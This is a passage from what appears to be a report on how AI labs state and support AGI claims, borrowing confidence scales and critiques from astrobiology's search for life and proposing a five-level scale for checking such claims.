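| 2 | Ruled out contamination | Yes | Yes, cautiously |
| 3 | Shown that life could produce the signal in that environment | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Shown that all known non-biological sources are implausible there | No | Arguably |
| 5 | Found a second, independent sign of life | No | No |
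| 6 | Ruled out explanations that others proposed after the announcement | No | No |
| 7 | Observed, in a follow-up study, behaviour that life there should show | No | No |

In 1996 the researchers concluded that the meteorite contained evidence of life, and most scientists later decided that it probably didn't. A yes-or-no view would treat that as a false claim, but on the scale it was a level 3 result that prompted much useful work on what counts as evidence. Green and colleagues expect some findings to move down the scale as critics examine them, and NASA's *Are We Alone in the Universe?* adds that scientists shouldn't treat the scale as a race to the top.

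Arthur and colleagues point out that, at level 2, astronomers can be almost certain that a gas is present and still have little idea whether anything alive made it. Lay readers easily confuse the two questions, and they can make the same mistake with claims about AI. A lab can be certain that its model scored 99.9 percent on a test and quite unsure what the score implies about general intelligence.

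The most serious criticism concerns level 4. Vickers, Cowie and colleagues, in *Confidence of Life Detection*, object that ruling out every *known* alternative is strong evidence after decades of searching for alternatives, but almost no evidence when the search has barely begun. A claim at level 4 can therefore deserve very high or very low confidence. Scientists once knew of no way for oxygen to build up in a planet's atmosphere without life, and now know several. In 1957 the astronomer William Sinton thought that certain bands in the light from Mars made plant life there "extremely likely", but the bands came from a heavy form of hydrogen in the Earth's air.

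Kipping and Wright (2023), in *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, work out how much this matters. Suppose that scientists want odds of at least *O* to 1 before they announce life. They can never reach those odds unless they first believe that

probability of an undiscovered natural explanation < 1 / (1 + *O*)

For odds of 10 to 1, that probability must be below about 9 percent, and for 100 to 1 it must be below 1 percent. Better telescopes don't remove this requirement. *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches* (2026) reaches a similar result for surveys of many planets. It finds that even a perfect instrument would leave astronomers with a very poor chance of a convincing detection if they assume nothing about how common life is or how often something else imitates it.

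AI testers are in much the same position as astrobiologists. A model may have passed a test without the ability being tested, in a way nobody has thought of, and people have been studying such shortcuts for only a few years. Vickers, writing in The Conversation (2023), advises astrobiologists to study what can imitate life as carefully as they study life itself. Labs could likewise pay people to look for ways to score highly without the ability, and report how long they looked.

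Other astrobiologists doubt that a single numerical scale can describe the evidence. The *Community Report from the Biosignatures Standards of Evidence Workshop* (2022) proposed five questions instead of levels, and scientists can answer them in any order. In a review, the National Academies called the questions valuable and scales useful for talking to journalists, but expected that it would be hard to get everyone to adopt any single scheme. Vickers and his colleagues would rather borrow the IPCC's approach. For AGI, the IPCC's terms seem better for beliefs about the future, while a scale of how thoroughly a claim has been checked seems better for reported results.

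*Astrobiology and the Transformation of Scientific Epistemology* (2026) uses the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between two kinds of reason to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence doesn't support it. If a lab claims that its model can run an office, repeated failures at office tasks would rebut the claim. Finding the test questions in the training data would undercut it, though the model might still be able to run an office. A careful announcement names at least one result of each kind that would change its claim.

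### Claiming too much and claiming too little

Researchers can mislead themselves with the names they give their programs. The computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked this habit in 1976 in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*. As Mitchell quotes him, a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question", because the name assumes what the researcher ought to show. He advised calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something. McDermott called such names wishful mnemonics, and Mitchell finds them in the names of tests too. After models outscored people on the "General Language Understanding Evaluation", headlines said that AI had outperformed humans at understanding language.

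McDermott also mocked a researcher who, in Ireson-Paine's summary, acts as though listing the faults of version I of a program were the same as writing version II. A lab does something similar when it lists what its models lack and acts as though the list had brought it most of the way to AGI.

His test works on whole sentences. "We are 80 percent of the way to G0034" makes a reader ask what G0034 is and how anyone measured the distance. If a sentence has no content left after the substitution, the word "AGI" was making it persuasive.

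Claims can also understate the evidence, an error that gets less attention. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, describes how language researchers, tired of hype, made AI systems sound less capable than they were. Many researchers cited a 2017 study in which adding a distracting sentence to a text fooled programs that answered questions about it. The best system in that study scored 39 out of 100 on the harder version of the test. A 2019 system scored 69, which halved the errors, but papers went on citing the old failure as a fact about current AI. Bowman also looked at ten analyses of language models presented at a 2021 conference, and none covered a model released after the summer of 2019.

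Some tests understate what models can do. Test makers sometimes keep only the questions that a particular model gets wrong, so that model will score zero however good it is, and similar models will do badly too. Theoretical arguments can also lead people to underestimate models. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, in the sense of a link between words and the world. Bowman accepts this for some definitions of meaning, but objects when others cite it as proof that models will do badly at tasks such as translation.

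Bowman gives two reasons to care about claims that understate what AI systems can do. A company that can see its system working will stop trusting critics who say it doesn't work, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. People who underestimate current systems will also prepare badly for future ones, a worry that looks well founded given how fast the field has progressed since 2021. Bowman also insists that hype is still a real problem, so his argument doesn't justify exaggeration by labs.

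His rule is that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the testers set out to trick it. A sceptic who wrote in December 2026 that AI agents can complete only 2.5 percent of freelance projects would break this rule, because 2.5 percent was the best result in October 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 41.3 percent on the same index.

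### Four claims rewritten

"We are a pre-AGI company" combines an intent with a stage. The company can't support the stage, because nobody has defined the sequence, but its plans and spending can support the intent. Since it knows its own aims, it also needs no hedge. The IPCC likewise lets its authors state overwhelming findings as plain facts. Only a change of aims would make the sentence false. With OpenAI's definition added, it becomes:

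> We are a company trying to build AGI, meaning AI that works largely on its own and does most economically valuable work better than people do.

The revised sentence is almost the same as the original. It no longer hints that AGI will come next, which may have been what investors liked most, but it will still be true if AGI never arrives.

"Our work is on the path to AGI" is a claim about direction, and the evidence for it comes in two parts of very different quality. Several independent tests show that models have improved across a wide range of tasks, so the evidence of progress is robust. The evidence that the same methods will reach the full breadth of human ability is limited, and agreement is low, as the AAAI survey and the disputes between Brockman and Yann LeCun show. By the IPCC's rules the company should not attach a probability. It should say what would change its mind:

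> Our models have improved over the past year at freelance projects and at learning unfamiliar games. We think this line of work will lead to AI that can do any mental work a person can, but the evidence is limited and many researchers disagree. Our models can't yet keep learning after training. If the solution to that problem has little to do with language models, we were wrong about the path to such AI.

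This version is much longer, and a press officer may have room for only one sentence. "We think our work will lead to AGI, though many researchers disagree" keeps the most important part. Neither version implies that the route to AGI is already known, but the longer one also makes it possible to show that the company was wrong.

For "We are 80 percent of the way", the writer has to go back to whoever produced the number and ask what it counts. If it counts points on a published test, the company should report the points, as in "GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 on the tests in *A Definition of AGI*, with zero for storing long-term memories". If it counts research problems, the company should publish the list. An invented example:

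> In 2024 we listed ten problems that we thought stood between us and AGI. We have solved eight. We don't know how hard the other two will be.

If the number doesn't count anything, the company should remove it. It can still write "Our new model is closer to AGI than last year's, but we can't say how much is left", provided the new model is at least as good as the old one at everything the company has tested. All these versions are less striking than the original claim, but readers can check how many problems on a list of ten a model has solved, and they will understand what has changed when that count rises from eight to nine.

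"AGI has arrived" depends almost entirely on the definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas can defend it, but on his definition the first large language models already qualified, so the sentence is no longer news about GPT-6 Astra. Under OpenAI's Charter, Astra's office results make the claim doubtful. At the launch the company could have written:

> GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar games, using software that preserves its reasoning between moves. It scored 62.7 percent with the test's standard software. It also completed 41 percent of the tasks on a benchmark of office processes. We have not shown that it meets our Charter's definition of AGI.

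The company gives up its announcement, a real loss on launch day, but it can report the games result, an impressive achievement that the argument over "AGI" largely overshadowed. Brockman could still have added that he personally believed AGI had arrived, as long as he said which definition he was using.

### A scale of checking for AGI claims

This report proposes the scale below, adapted from the one for signs of life. No lab or standards body uses it. It applies to claims that a particular system meets all or part of a particular definition of AGI.

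| Level | What people have done |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer has named a definition and published a result that bears on it |
| 2 | The result holds on new questions, and the developer has disclosed the harness and any human help |
| 3 | Outsiders have reproduced the result, and a different kind of test agrees with it |
| 4 | Outsiders have tested every ability in the definition and found none below the required level |
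| 5 | The result has held up on tests that critics designed after the announcement, and in ordinary work |

Jensen Huang's claim that "AGI has arrived" doesn't reach level 1, because he didn't say which definition he was using. The narrower claim that Astra learns unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do is arguably at level 2. It would reach level 3 if Astra also learned quickly on a test without grid games.

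A company could choose an easy definition, pass every level of the scale and advertise a "level 5 AGI", so a level means nothing unless the definition appears beside it. Journalists would probably report level 3 as "60 percent of the way", the same mistake as with OpenAI's five levels. Vickers's objection also applies, because a result can pass level 3 while everyone overlooks the same shortcut. The scale also wouldn't help with forecasts or claims about direction, because nobody can reproduce a result that doesn't exist yet.

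The biggest practical problem may be that outsiders could need a year or more to test every ability in a broad definition, while labs now replace their best models within months. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Each new model has to start again at level 1.
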